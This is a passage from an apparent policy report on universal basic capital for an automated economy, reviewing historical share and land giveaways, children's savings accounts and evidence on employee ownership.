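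One version would open accounts only for workers in an industry where unemployment had risen to 1.5 times its ten-year average. This directs the money to people who need it but weakens the insurance. By the time an industry qualifies, share prices may already have risen, and its workers would miss that gain. They would do better with shares they owned before the layoffs, or with cash afterwards.

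Another way to pay for adults' accounts is to tax the revenue companies earn from data. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised the idea of a "data dividend" in 2019 and asked the Berggruen Institute to work out how it might operate. The consultants it hired considered a 1% tax on the Californian revenue that large companies earn from data through targeted advertising, online marketplaces and the sale of personal records. The proceeds would go into a state fund in which every adult had an account.

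Based on 2021 figures, the tax would have raised $434 million a year, about $14 for each of California's roughly 30 million adults. Giving each of them $1,000 a year would have required a tax rate of around 70%. Berggruen and Gardels expect much higher revenue now that AI has made these companies more valuable, and they would extend the tax to companies that train AI models on people's data. They concede that companies might leave a state that acted alone.

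### The evidence on small endowments

The best test of giving children a small amount of capital is SEED for Oklahoma Kids, a randomised trial that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis began in 2007. They recruited about 2,700 mothers of newborns and randomly selected half to have a college savings account with $1,000 in it opened for their child. The state opened these accounts automatically, and almost no family refused. The other half got nothing from the trial but could still open an account themselves.

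About 16% of mothers in the first group opened another account of their own, compared with about 1% in the other group, though most saved little. When the children were around four, mothers in the first group reported slightly fewer symptoms of depression and slightly better social and emotional development in their children. The effect on development was clearest in poorer families.

Random selection makes it likely that the accounts caused these differences. But the mothers described their own children, so a more hopeful mother might have rated her child better even if the child was no different. The families also couldn't spend the money yet, so any benefit came from expecting to have it. The children only reached 18 in 2025, so the early results can't show whether $1,000 at birth gets more people through college.

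Britain tried something similar with its Child Trust Fund, which gave most children born between September 2002 and the start of 2011 a £250 voucher to open an account, or £500 in poorer families. Many got a second payment at seven. If parents didn't use the voucher within a year, the tax office opened an account for the child. A new government ended the scheme to save money. Berggruen and Gardels call it a clear success at encouraging saving, because the 6.3 million accounts were worth £9 billion by April 2023 and the government had put in £2 billion.

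This evidence is weaker than it looks. Part of the other £7 billion is investment growth, and part is money that parents might have saved for their children anyway. Better-off parents also added to the accounts more often. Many of the children whose accounts the tax office opened may never have heard of the accounts. In 2024 the office reported about 670,000 unclaimed accounts belonging to people aged 18 to 22, averaging around £2,200 each and nearly £1.5 billion in total.

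Parents don't have to apply for Connecticut's baby bonds. The state invests $3,200 for every child born since July 2023 whose birth was covered by its public health insurance for people on low incomes. Officials expect each stake to be worth between $11,000 and $24,000, depending on when the owner claims it. A claimant must live in Connecticut, take a course on managing money, and spend the money on education, a home or business in the state, or retirement savings. Nobody can claim before 2041, so we don't yet know how people will use the money.

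How a scheme enrols people strongly affects how many it reaches. Maine's college savings grant reached only about 40% of newborns when parents had to opt in, and Trump Accounts have so far paid the $1,000 to about a quarter of those eligible. Oklahoma reached nearly everyone in its trial by opening the accounts and depositing the money itself. Britain did this too, but didn't make sure the children would know about their accounts at 18.

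### How much capital would replace a wage

Most of these sums are too small to support anyone. An income of $1,000 a month requires about $300,000 of shares if the owner draws 4% a year. For 270 million American adults, that comes to $81 trillion, more than the roughly $65 trillion of shares that American households held outside their retirement accounts in mid-2026. Even if the government confiscated those shares and divided them equally, they wouldn't provide this modest basic income at a 4% draw.

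The sum would change if automation raised profits several times over, as most advocates envision. If the shares were worth five times as much, citizens would need only about a quarter of them to draw the same $1,000 a month. Advocates can also reply that they never meant small accounts to replace a wage. Gardels calls the children's accounts a new direction rather than a cure for inequality, and Cannon expects an Innovation Account to pay for retraining or a new business.

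A harder problem is the delay before people can use the money. A child born in 2026 can't withdraw money from a Trump Account until 2044, and the first people to benefit from the 2% levy would wait at least 20 years. Gardels suggests building up savings while most people still have jobs, as Australia has done since the early 1990s by requiring employers to contribute to retirement accounts. Australians now have about $4.2 trillion in these accounts, more than the country produces in a year. But the contributions depend on wages, so the accounts grow fastest for people with well-paid jobs, and contributions stop when a job ends. If agents replace many workers within ten years, people will need an income long before accounts that start today are large enough to provide one.

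## What happened when governments gave citizens shares or land

Giving everyone shares helps people only if the shares hold their value and people keep them long enough to benefit. Governments have tried this several times since the 1970s, and they gave away land long before that. They mostly wanted to get rid of state companies, settle a frontier or end a land dispute, but the recipients had to choose whether to keep or sell what they were given, as owners of AI shares would.

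### British Columbia's five free shares

In 1979 the Canadian province of British Columbia offered every resident five free shares in a new company, the British Columbia Resources Investment Corporation. The company held pulp mills, sawmills and a stake in a gas pipeline company, many of which an earlier government had rescued to save jobs. The shares were issued at $6 each, so the gift came to $30 a person. Residents could buy up to 5,000 more at the same price, and the premier, Bill Bennett, hoped owning a few would encourage them to buy more.

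According to BCBusiness' *1970s*, 87% of British Columbia residents took the free shares, and residents spent $487 million on additional ones. The price reached $9 in early 1980, then fell below $4 by the autumn of 1982 and below $3 in 1984. A share consolidation in 1995 wiped out what was left.

British Columbia's *Resource Investment Corporation Act* (1979) let people sell their shares but, to prevent concentrated ownership, limited any single holder to 1% of the voting shares, or 3% for mutual and pension funds. The owners still lost money because the company did badly. The 12 million free shares were worth $72 million at the issue price. If residents had held all the extra shares they had bought until 1984, they would have lost over $240 million on them, more than three times the value of the free shares.

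The free shares didn't give every holder a vote in the company. The opposition wanted them to, but a minister answered that this would be administratively impractical (Legislative Assembly of British Columbia, *1979 Legislative Session*, 1979).

### Vouchers in Russia and Czechoslovakia

After communism, Russia and Czechoslovakia had thousands of state firms to privatise and few citizens with the money to buy them. Both countries issued vouchers that people could exchange for shares.

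In October 1992, Russia began issuing nearly 150 million vouchers, one for almost every adult and child, for a small fee. People could use a voucher to bid for shares, put it into an investment fund or sell it straight away. Many sold, in a year when prices rose more than twentyfold and wiped out most people's savings. A voucher usually sold for between $5 and $20. At $20 each, all the vouchers together were worth about $3 billion. A decade later, investors valued a single oil company, Yukos, at around ten times that. Many who kept their vouchers put them into funds that collapsed or never paid anything. At most firms, managers and workers could buy a majority of the shares on easy terms, and managers then bought many of the workers' shares.

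The vouchers explain why ordinary Russians got so little, but the biggest fortunes came mostly from loans to the government. In 1995 and 1996, a few banks lent it money against its stakes in oil and metals companies, and ended up with the stakes when it didn't repay.

Czechoslovakia didn't let people sell their vouchers. From 1992 every adult could pay 1,035 crowns, about a week's wages, for a booklet of 1,000 points, which they could use to bid for shares. Few people were interested until Viktor Kožený, a young Harvard graduate, advertised a fund and promised to pay investors ten times the price of the booklet after a year and a day. About 8.5 million people took part in the first round and gave about 70% of their points to investment funds.

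A fund manager who controlled a company but owned little of it could profit by selling its assets cheaply to another business he owned. Czechs called this "tunnelling", and weak securities laws did little to stop it. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and in 2010 a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence. The ban on selling points had kept people from selling them for the price of a week's groceries, but it didn't protect them from tunnelling by the funds they had chosen.

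### Iran's justice shares

In 2006 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, began distributing "justice shares" in state companies to people on low incomes. According to Euromoney's *The role of ‘Justice’ shares*, each person could receive up to 20 million rials' worth, then about $2,200, and repay over ten years. Holders couldn't sell their shares. Al-Monitor (2019) reported that they had received only meagre dividends and were still not direct shareholders because of legal and technical obstacles.

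Iran's supreme leader approved trading in Justice Shares in April 2020, when the scheme had more than 49 million holders, according to Mondo Visione's *Tehran Stock Exchange* (2020). Holders had a month to decide whether to own their shares directly, according to IntelliNews' *Iran plans $19bn stock market boost with release of “Justice Shares”*. The government let them sell a fifth of their shares at first and later allowed 60%, to avoid flooding the market.

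Holders sold 8 billion shares for about $600 million, most of them in the first few months, while the market was rising. Once the market fell, there weren't enough buyers. An official told the Financial Tribune that more than 90% of the people who had placed sale orders hadn't received any money.

Trends MENA's *Tehran to issue 20 million more Justice Shares* puts the companies' value at $21.8 billion, or about $445 per holder, and says portfolios had grown nearly tenfold. But the rial had lost most of its value since 2006, so much of that growth was inflation. Iran had trouble finding buyers because it let tens of millions of people sell at once. Accounts that unlock as each child turns 18 should mostly avoid this problem.

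### Mongolia's coal shares

Mongolia's parliament gave citizens 14.75% of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state coal company, in April 2012. Each person got 1,072 shares valued at 933 tugrik apiece, or about a million tugrik in all, according to gogo.mn's *Earnings per share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi stands at MNT 48*. The shares were meant to fulfil an election promise of 1.5 million tugrik per person.

Citizens could not sell their shares on the stock market because the company had postponed its listing. In May, a few weeks before the next election, the government offered to buy back each citizen's stake for a million tugrik. More than half the country accepted, which cost roughly $1 billion, or a tenth of GDP, according to a news report on assa.mn. Critics objected that the mine had not yet produced the revenue that was supposed to fund the payments.

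The cash was a reasonable choice. The company ran at a loss until 2017, and six years after the giveaway citizens still owned their shares "in name only", according to a report reposted in Seenthis' *Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi decides to restore 1072 shares*. The company then began registering nearly 2.5 million holders. By 2026 it had 3.5 million Mongolian shareholders, roughly the country's population, so the shares are widely held again.

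Shareholders do receive dividends, but the amounts vary widely. From the profits of 2024, each holder of 1,072 shares was due 285,000 tugrik, about $80, according to the Mongolian Stock Exchange (2025). The dividend for 2025 was a quarter as large, at 63,242 tugrik after tax, or $18 (Oyun-Erdene, 2026, *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30*). At that rate, a holder would need nearly 16 years to collect the million tugrik that the government offered in 2012. A national stake in one coal company rises and falls with the price of coal, and a stake in one AI developer would similarly depend on how a single business performs.

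### The Alaska Native corporations

The longest test of shares that people can't sell comes from Alaska, where the US Congress settled Native land claims in 1971. It transferred 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to 12 regional corporations and around 200 village corporations. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living elsewhere, got a share of the money but no land. Almost 80,000 people enrolled, and most got 100 shares in a regional corporation. They could leave the shares to their heirs but couldn't sell them for 20 years. Before that period ended, Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, which none of the regional corporations has done.

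More than half a century later, Native families still own the corporations and the land. Whether the shares have made them better off depends on their corporation. Several lost heavily in their first two decades on businesses such as fish processing and construction, and one went through bankruptcy. Others have earned enough from oil, minerals or government contracts to pay thousands of dollars a year to someone with 100 shares. The 1971 law narrows these gaps by requiring each regional corporation to share 70% of its net income from timber and minerals with the others.

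The set of shares was also fixed, so anyone born after the law passed got none unless a relative left or gave them some. Some corporations have since voted to issue shares to younger members, which reduces everyone else's dividend. A scheme for AI shares would need a rule for newborns from the start.

### Free land for settlers

Governments gave citizens land before they gave them shares, and on a larger scale. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, an adult American could claim 160 acres of public land, most of it taken from Native peoples, for a small fee. After living on the land and farming it for five years, settlers owned it and could sell it. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, covering around a tenth of the country's land.

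Land under the Homestead Act was nearly free, but settlers still needed money for animals, tools, seed and enough food to last until the first harvest, and a large share of claims failed. Ranchers and timber companies also got land by paying people to file claims for them. It's hard to tell how much the Act helped the settlers who succeeded, because people who chose to go west and managed to stay for five years might have done well anyway.

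Georgia's Cherokee Land Lottery of 1832 avoids this problem because chance decided who got the land. The state gave away territory belonging to the Cherokee, whom the US government later forced out. Nearly all eligible white men entered, and winners could sell at once without seeing their plot. *Up from Poverty?* (Bleakley and Ferrie, 2012) traced winners and losers in the 1850 census. The land was worth between $464 and $716 in 1850 dollars, and winners were on average $748 richer than losers 18 years later. The average gain had therefore lasted, even though winners were free to sell the land and spend the money.

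But the gain went mainly to men who would have been in the middle or at the top anyway. The number of very poor men hardly changed, according to Michigan Radio's summary of the research. A 50-year follow-up, *Shocking Behavior*, found that winners had slightly more children but were no more likely to send them to school, and their sons were no better off as adults.

This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a single gift of capital will make poor families better off for generations. The poorest winners may have lacked the money or skill to use land, in which case shares might do better because they need no equipment. Georgia also had few schools for children in the 1830s.

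### Reservation land with and without the right to sell

The best evidence on sale rules comes from the US allotment policy, which did great harm. Before the 1880s, tribes such as the Cherokee and Creek owned their land in common and forbade members to sell any without permission. ICT's *How US Allotment Policy Devastated Native Lands* describes how these rules supported large cattle ranches and many small farms. Between 1887 and 1934, the US government broke up reservations into individual allotments, often of 160 acres, and opened much of the remaining land to settlers.

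The government first held each allotment in trust, so the owner could use it but not sell it. Owners whom officials judged "competent" could then get full title, which let them sell the land but required them to pay property tax on it. Officials gave full title to some people who hadn't asked for it. Many sold because they were poor, and others lost their land over debts or unpaid taxes.

Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million over the period. Most of the land lost was land the government had declared surplus, but owners of allotments also lost about 27 million acres, roughly two-thirds of what they had received.

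Congress stopped the policy in 1934 and kept the land that was still in trust there permanently, so plots that people could sell lay next to plots that they couldn't. *Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard) uses satellite images to compare immediate neighbours, and finds that plots with full title are 13% more likely to be developed. Neighbouring plots have similar soil and roads, so the right to sell is a plausible cause, though officials may have given full title to the more capable farmers. The comparison also doesn't measure who benefits, and a family that lost its land in 1915 gains nothing from a productive farm there.

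Part of the cost comes from inheritance. *The Costs of 'Tenancy in Common'* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2019), an earlier draft of the study, explains that the heirs of trust land share the rent and must agree almost unanimously before anyone can sell the land or change its use. If every owner leaves a plot to four children, it has 64 owners after three generations. A rent of $1,600 a year then pays each owner $25, and one owner who objects can block a new barn. According to Turtle Talk's *New Scholarship on Property Institutions and Income Dissipation in Indian Country* (2014), reservation land has millions of these shared claims. The problem also exists outside reservations. VoxEU cites a 1980 estimate that half of all Black-owned land in the rural South was under a similar form of shared ownership.

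This is much less of a problem with shares. A company can pay small dividends to 64 owners without needing them to agree on anything, and its managers decide what to build. A ban on selling shares should therefore do less damage to production than a ban on selling land.

### Why equal holdings become unequal

Ownership can become concentrated even if nobody is cheated and nobody sells. Suppose two households each receive $10,000 of shares that return 5% a year after inflation. One spends the return every year and the other reinvests it.

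| Years | Household that spends | Household that reinvests | Reinvesting household's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 10 | $10,000 | $16,289 | 62% |
| 30 | $10,000 | $43,219 | 81% |
| 60 | $10,000 | $186,792 | 95% |

The household that spends still has all its original shares and still gets $500 a year, while the other household's yearly return has grown to more than $9,000. The first household may have needed the money for rent. In February 2025, Mongolians voted on what to do with their coal dividends. Of the first 256,000 voters, 243,000 wanted cash and 12,000 chose a savings fund (gogo.mn, 2025).

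Differences in returns have the same effect as differences in saving. If both households reinvest everything but one earns 8% a year and the other 3%, after 30 years the first has about $100,600 and the second $24,300, so the first again holds 81% of the total.

Gaps of this size are realistic. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, draws on research by Fagereng and colleagues, who found that households' returns on wealth differ persistently, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. In Wossnig's simulation, these differences are the main cause of wealth concentration. Without redistribution, the richest 1% end up with about 24% of all wealth and the richest tenth with 53%, similar to their shares in rich countries today.

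Richer investors also tend to earn higher returns. The largest American university endowments outperformed smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, probably because they could pay for better managers and invest in more kinds of assets. Giving every citizen shares in an index fund would reduce this advantage but not remove it, because index funds can't buy most private companies.

### Capital in the 22nd Century

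So far, wages have limited this process, because people who sell or spend all their capital can save more from their later pay. Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that full automation would remove this limit.

They start from Piketty's claim that these differences in saving and returns make inequality grow until something interrupts it. They think this was wrong about the past because the return on capital fell and wages rose as capital accumulated, which is much the same reason Herbert Simon gave in 1965. But if robots can do all the work, returns stay high however much capital people accumulate, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

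Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything, to show how unequal incomes could become. In America it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth had the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to around 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The American figure would probably go above 0.75, because much of poorer families' wealth is in ordinary houses, which robots wouldn't make more productive. The share of American corporate capital in private firms, which small investors mostly can't buy into, has also risen, from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

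An equal distribution of shares would make this economy much more equal at first, but differences in saving and returns would begin to widen inequality again, and a family that spent all its shares could never earn them back. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that capital can't move to avoid it. They also suggest making the rich spend a minimum amount each year and, if nothing else is done, limiting how much poorer people can spend, so that they don't use up assets their descendants will need.

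Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital's share of income would reach 100%, though it could rise a long way. For it to reach 100%, either people must become useless at everything, or capital must grow faster than labour income forever. Investors will keep adding machines only if the return covers the value the machines lose as they age, plus what investors want for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, and savers might want another 3%, so each new machine would have to earn more than 33% a year, however many already existed. If the return ever dropped below that, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

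Albrecht also argues that the tax would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, a capital tax makes them invest less until the return before tax rises enough to compensate. Workers then have less equipment and earn less. A worldwide tax wouldn't prevent this, because people could still avoid the tax by saving less. This is a strong objection while most people live on wages, but it matters less in the economy Trammell and Patel describe, where few wages remain. They accept that the tax would slow growth.

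Another critic, the economist Tom Holden, suggested taxing what people consume, since differences in consumption matter more than differences in wealth. Trammell and Patel reply that this could even out incomes after tax but would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, with a few people.

A more hopeful objection is that people will always pay for human performers, carers and cooks, which would keep wages up. Trammell argues in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) that this is possible but unlikely to keep labour's share of income high, because other scarce or novel goods will compete for the same money and time. Americans spend only 1.1% of GDP on arts, entertainment and recreation.

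Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts the arithmetic but finds the premises absurd. If AI systems can do everything better than people, he sees no reason to expect people to keep owning most of the capital or controlling the government that taxes it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, likewise expects the human share of capital to fall towards zero. If they are right, neither shares nor cash payments funded by taxing capital would protect citizens.

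### Letting people sell

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka expect, as Restrepo does, that nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of machines. They favour universal basic capital as one of the few policies that could still reduce inequality, but argue that people must not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings, or the policy would lose its effect on inequality.

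A ban on selling the shares mostly hurts people who are short of money. Suppose the shares are worth $2,000 and pay $100 a year. An owner with credit card debt at 20% interest would save the same $100 a year by paying off $500 of the debt, so shares they can't sell are worth only $500 to them. The ban therefore takes away three-quarters of the gift's value for this owner, but none of it for a rich owner who never meant to sell. The indebted owner can't borrow against the shares either, because a lender couldn't seize them.

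A ban also doesn't keep ownership equal by itself. In the example of the two households, neither sold a share, and the reinvesting household still ended up with 95% of the wealth. If the law stopped it from buying more citizen shares, it could buy ordinary ones or property. The ban does secure the other household's $500 a year, provided the company or fund does well, and that may be enough if the aim is to give everyone an income.

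Governments can limit selling without banning it outright. A lock-up of 18 or 20 years, as in today's accounts and proposals, stops people from selling in a panic or just before an election, but only until it ends. A government could also let people sell a small part of their holding each year, or let them sell only to a public fund at the market price. The fund would keep private buyers from getting the shares, but buying them could cost it a great deal in a bad year.

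In the 1990s, the economist John Roemer proposed giving every adult coupons to exchange for shares in mutual funds, an idea Growiec and colleagues see as a forerunner of universal basic capital. People could move their coupons to a better fund but couldn't sell them for money, so the rich couldn't buy out the poor. When someone died, their coupons would go back to the state, which would issue new ones to young adults. This would solve the problems of Alaskans born too late and of 64 heirs to one field. But two of the main reasons people want to own property are to have something to sell in an emergency and something to leave to their children, and the coupons would provide neither.

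## Owning part of the firm one works for

About 11 million employed Americans take part in employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs), which grew out of Louis Kelso's ideas.

### How the plans work

An ESOP often starts when the owner of a private company wants to retire and sells the shares to a trust for the staff, which borrows the money to buy them. As the company pays off the loan over several years, the trust credits shares to each worker's account, usually in proportion to pay. Suppose the company is worth $10 million and has 100 workers. If it is still worth $10 million when the loan is repaid, the workers hold an average of $100,000 each without having put in any savings.

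The British Parliament created the employee ownership trust in 2014. Pendleton and Robinson (2025), in *Employee ownership trusts*, explain that the trust must hold more than half of the company for the staff as a group. Workers get no shares of their own, but the company can then pay each of them a bonus of up to £3,600 a year free of income tax. In 89% of cases the seller collects the money from the company's future income, over 6.4 years on average. In 37% of cases the staff had no influence on the design, and 21% of companies told them about the change only when it happened or afterwards.

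Share purchase plans are simpler, since workers buy stock in their employer at a discount and own it outright. In a worker cooperative, the members own the business and each has one vote, no matter how much capital they put in.

| | Who pays | What a worker has | Who votes | After losing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ESOP | The company | An account holding shares | The trustee, on most matters | The value of the account, sometimes after a wait |
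| UK employee ownership trust | The company | A possible yearly bonus | The trustees | Nothing more |
| Share purchase plan | The worker, at a discount | Ordinary shares | The worker | Keeps the shares |
| Worker cooperative | The members, partly from past profits | Membership, often with a capital account | Members, one vote each | Usually gets the capital back |

### How many people they reach

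The National Center for Employee Ownership, an American non-profit, counted 6,609 employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) for 2023, the latest year with data. According to its *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026), the plans had 15.1 million participants, including former staff, and more than $2 trillion in assets. But only $398 billion of this was stock in the employer, about as much as the poorer half of American households own in shares outside retirement accounts. Most of the rest was other retirement savings at listed companies, where employer stock made up 9% of the plans' assets. At private companies it made up 66%, or about $83,000 per participant.

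Share purchase plans are also common, and an estimated 57% of listed US companies offer one. Worker cooperatives are rare. NCEO puts the total at about 751, and they employ roughly 10,000 people, though the US Department of Labor reports that their number has more than doubled in ten years.

Britain had about 2,824 employee-owned businesses with some 548,000 employee owners in March 2026, according to Cuthbert (2026), in *EO Sector Closes in on 3,000 Businesses*. New conversions paused early in the year because the government had cut a tax break for owners who sell to an employee ownership trust. These owners used to pay no capital gains tax on the sale, but half the gain has been taxable since 26 November 2025, according to HMRC's *HS277 Employee Ownership Trusts and Capital Gains Tax (2026)* (2026). The pause suggests that the tax break was a large part of why owners sold to trusts.

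### Do employee-owned firms perform better?

Firms with employee owners perform slightly better on average than other firms. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) pooled 102 studies covering 56,984 firms in *Employee ownership and firm performance*. They found an average correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of all firms had employee owners, about 52% of those firms would do better than the median firm, compared with 48% of the others.

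*Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity*, which uses US Census data on individual workplaces, links adopting an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) to a gain of 5.6% to 6.7% in output per worker. It also links every extra $100,000 of ESOP assets per worker to a gain of about 26%. The second figure is hard to interpret because more productive companies have more valuable shares, so higher productivity probably explains some of the difference in ESOP assets.

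One reason to expect small effects is that workers share the reward for their effort with the other owners. In a company that 1,000 workers own equally, someone whose extra effort adds $1,000 to profits gets $1 of it. *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) reports results consistent with this. Plans holding less than 5% of the shares at moderately sized firms made both workers and shareholders better off, and the effects were weaker at firms with more employees. Some larger plans also raised productivity and pay, but their average effect was small. Firms often set up these larger plans for reasons other than raising productivity, such as saving cash by paying staff in shares or fending off a takeover.

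Workers may also monitor one another. *Does employee ownership improve performance?* (Kruse, 2022) cites a study of over 40,000 workers in which those with company stock or other group incentives were more likely to say they would act if a colleague wasn't working well.

Selection could explain much of the link between employee ownership and performance, and perhaps all of a correlation as small as 0.04. Lenders are more likely to finance an ESOP at a company with steady earnings, and NCEO warns that perhaps only companies already doing well can become ESOPs. Many studies compare the same firm before and after it adopts a plan, which removes permanent differences between firms but not the possibility that owners adopt plans when business is about to improve. Laboratory experiments that randomly assign people to employee-owned "firms" do find higher productivity, but a short experiment is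 weak evidence about what happens over years in a real job. Kruse notes that nobody has run a true field experiment on employee ownership, though one on profit sharing had good results.

### Pay, savings and layoffs

Employee ownership would do little for workers if they paid for it through lower wages. Kruse reports that a study of all ESOP adoptions from 1980 to 2001 found that wages, not counting the ESOP, stayed the same or rose. Another study found that workers with an extra dollar of employer stock had 94 cents more total wealth, so the stock seemed to replace very little other saving. However, careful savers may be more likely to keep their stock, which would produce the same pattern. The evidence on cooperatives is mixed, with wages higher than at conventional firms in Uruguay but lower in Italy.

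The economists Fidan Ana Kurtulus and Douglas Kruse studied layoffs at more than 8,000 listed US companies between 1999 and 2011, a period with two recessions. Companies with employee ownership had half as many layoffs as the others, according to Rutgers School of Management and Labor Relations' *Employee Ownership Companies Laid Off Half as Many Workers as Other Firms* (2017), an announcement from Kruse's own university. The announcement calls the link conclusive, but a review of their book, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee ownership as an employment stabilizer* (2023), is more cautious, because stable firms may attract workers who want to stay a long time and the result for bankruptcies and liquidations alone wasn't statistically significant. Firms with employee owners also hired more slowly in good times, so they may offer steadier jobs but not more of them.

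### United Airlines and Enron

If an employer fails, its employee owners can lose their jobs and their savings together. In 1994, United Airlines staff got 55% of its parent company in return for $4.9 billion in wage and benefit concessions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If United Succeeds, Others May Follow*. *United Airlines* (1999) reports that pilots and machinists took pay cuts of roughly 12% to 15% for six years, and non-union staff took 8.25%, in exchange for six years of job security. A pilot on $100,000 who took a 15% cut gave up $90,000 over the six years. The flight attendants did not take part.

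United filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, and its reorganisation wiped out the old shares. The president of the ESOP Association, a trade group, admitted that employee ownership had not got the company through its troubles (Keeling, 2002, in *Lessons Learned From United's Employee Stock Ownership Plan*). Employee ownership probably didn't cause those troubles either, since US Airways had gone bankrupt four months earlier, during the slump that followed the attacks of September 2001.

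Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, shows that workers can be badly exposed to their firm's failure even if they own little of the firm. At the end of 2000, Enron stock made up 62% of the assets in the company's main retirement savings plan (Purcell 2002, *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans*). The shares fell from more than $80 to less than 70 cents in a year. A worker with $100,000 in the plan, 62% of it in Enron stock, would have lost about $61,000 on that stock.

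Advocates reply that United was unusual. Corey Rosen, then head of NCEO, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Merits of Employee Ownership Tested at United* that only 3% of employee ownership arrangements involved such wage concessions. If the shares come on top of normal pay, a worker whose employer fails loses a bonus rather than shares bought with forgone wages. The 2016 version of *Does employee ownership improve performance?* adds that job loss is the biggest financial risk for most workers, so a plan that makes jobs more secure could reduce their overall risk. These are good arguments for a typical ESOP, but a worker who had counted on the shares for retirement would still be short of money if the firm failed.

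Diversification rules also help, but they have a large gap. Traditional US pensions can put no more than 10% of their assets into the employer's stock, while savings plans like Enron's have no such limit, according to the Pension Rights Center's *A 401(k) lesson learned*. In 2006, Congress made it easier for workers at listed companies to sell employer stock in these plans. ESOPs at private companies have looser rules because their purpose is to hold the employer's stock. Their participants can generally move part of their account into other investments once they are 55 and have been in the plan for ten years. These ESOPs hold 66% of their assets in employer stock, slightly more than Enron's plan did, though many of their participants also have a separate retirement plan.

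### When an employee-owned firm automates

Employee owners have a reason to welcome automation, because they get part of the profit. In *Corporate Governance, Ownership, and the Introduction of New Technology*, Adrianto and Ben-Ner looked for mentions of robots and AI in job advertisements from some 370,000 US manufacturing plants between 2010 and 2022. By 2022, about 2% of plants in firms with employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) used robots, compared with 0.5% of other plants. Plants in ESOP firms still had about twice the odds of using robots after adjusting for differences such as size, industry, location and whether the firm was listed. The difference in AI use was no longer statistically significant after the same adjustments.

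Plants in ESOP firms also increased their job advertising more than other plants after adopting robots or AI. But a plant can advertise more because staff are leaving. The headcount data cover only 36 ESOP plants with robots and 40 with AI, and the study mostly predates AI agents that can do a whole job.

Suppose the invented firm from the first section has sales of $10 million and 60 workers who each earn $100,000. Such agents then replace 50 of the workers. Compute and licences cost $1 million a year, and profit rises from $4 million to $8 million, all of which the firm pays out. The table shows each person's income from the firm.

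| | Before | Each of the 10 who stay | Each of the 50 who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff own 30%, leavers keep their shares | $120,000 | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Staff own 30%, only current staff share the profit | $120,000 | $340,000 | $0 |
| Staff own 100%, leavers keep their shares | $167,000 | $233,000 | $133,000 |
| Staff own 100%, only current staff share the profit | $167,000 | $900,000 | $0 |

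The third row is close to Freeman's thought experiment. The leavers lose a fifth of their income, but they have their time back, and any new job that pays more than about $33,000 would give them a higher total income than before. With 30% of the shares, they would need a job that pays more than $80,000.

Most plans don't let leavers keep a share of later profits. A British trust works like the second or fourth row, while a private company's ESOP usually pays leavers what their shares are worth when it cashes them out. Leavers who are cashed out before the agents have raised profits miss most of the gain. If only current staff share the profit, those who stay also gain from getting rid of their colleagues. In a cooperative the 50 could vote the plan down, but in a trust managers and trustees decide.

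The evidence on layoffs may not carry over to automation either. In a recession, a firm has reason to keep skilled staff because it will need them again when sales recover. It no longer has that reason if an agent has permanently taken over their work.

Employee ownership also does nothing for people the firm never hires. A graduate who can't find a first job because agents do the junior work has no employer to get shares from. Employee ownership doesn't help people who work for the government, for themselves or for a firm that fails because a competitor automated first, either. And a highly automated company may make enormous profits with very few staff, so even generous employee ownership there would make only a few people rich.

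### Shares for displaced workers

Some recent proposals would give shares to workers because they lost their jobs. Kaminska (2026), in *The world needs AI-furlough to save middle classes*, calls for a law requiring firms that replace workers with AI to give those workers long-term, dividend-paying shares. The amount would depend on their old salary and the productivity gain. The firm would issue new shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. Workers could keep the shares or sell them to pay for retraining. Contractors would qualify if AI replaced their work inside a firm, but public-sector staff would need a different arrangement because their employers have no equity to give.

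Kaminska argues that if AI makes a firm more productive, the extra value should comfortably cover the cost of the new shares. In the invented firm, this time with no employee owners, the 50 workers lose $5 million a year in wages and profit rises by $4 million. The whole gain wouldn't replace their pay, and giving them all of it would leave the firm no reason to automate. If the workers got a quarter of the shares, each would receive $40,000 a year and the old owners would still be $2 million a year better off.

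This depends on the firm keeping the gain. If competitors buy the same agents and prices fall until profit is back at $4 million, each worker's dividend drops to $20,000, and the old owners end up with less than before. Firms could also avoid the law by not replacing people who quit, or a new company could enter the trade with no staff to displace. Kaminska accepts that workers would benefit only while their old employer stayed solvent, and says that people who truly work for themselves will gain from AI directly. Such a gain is doubtful if competition drives the price of their work down to the cost of running an agent.

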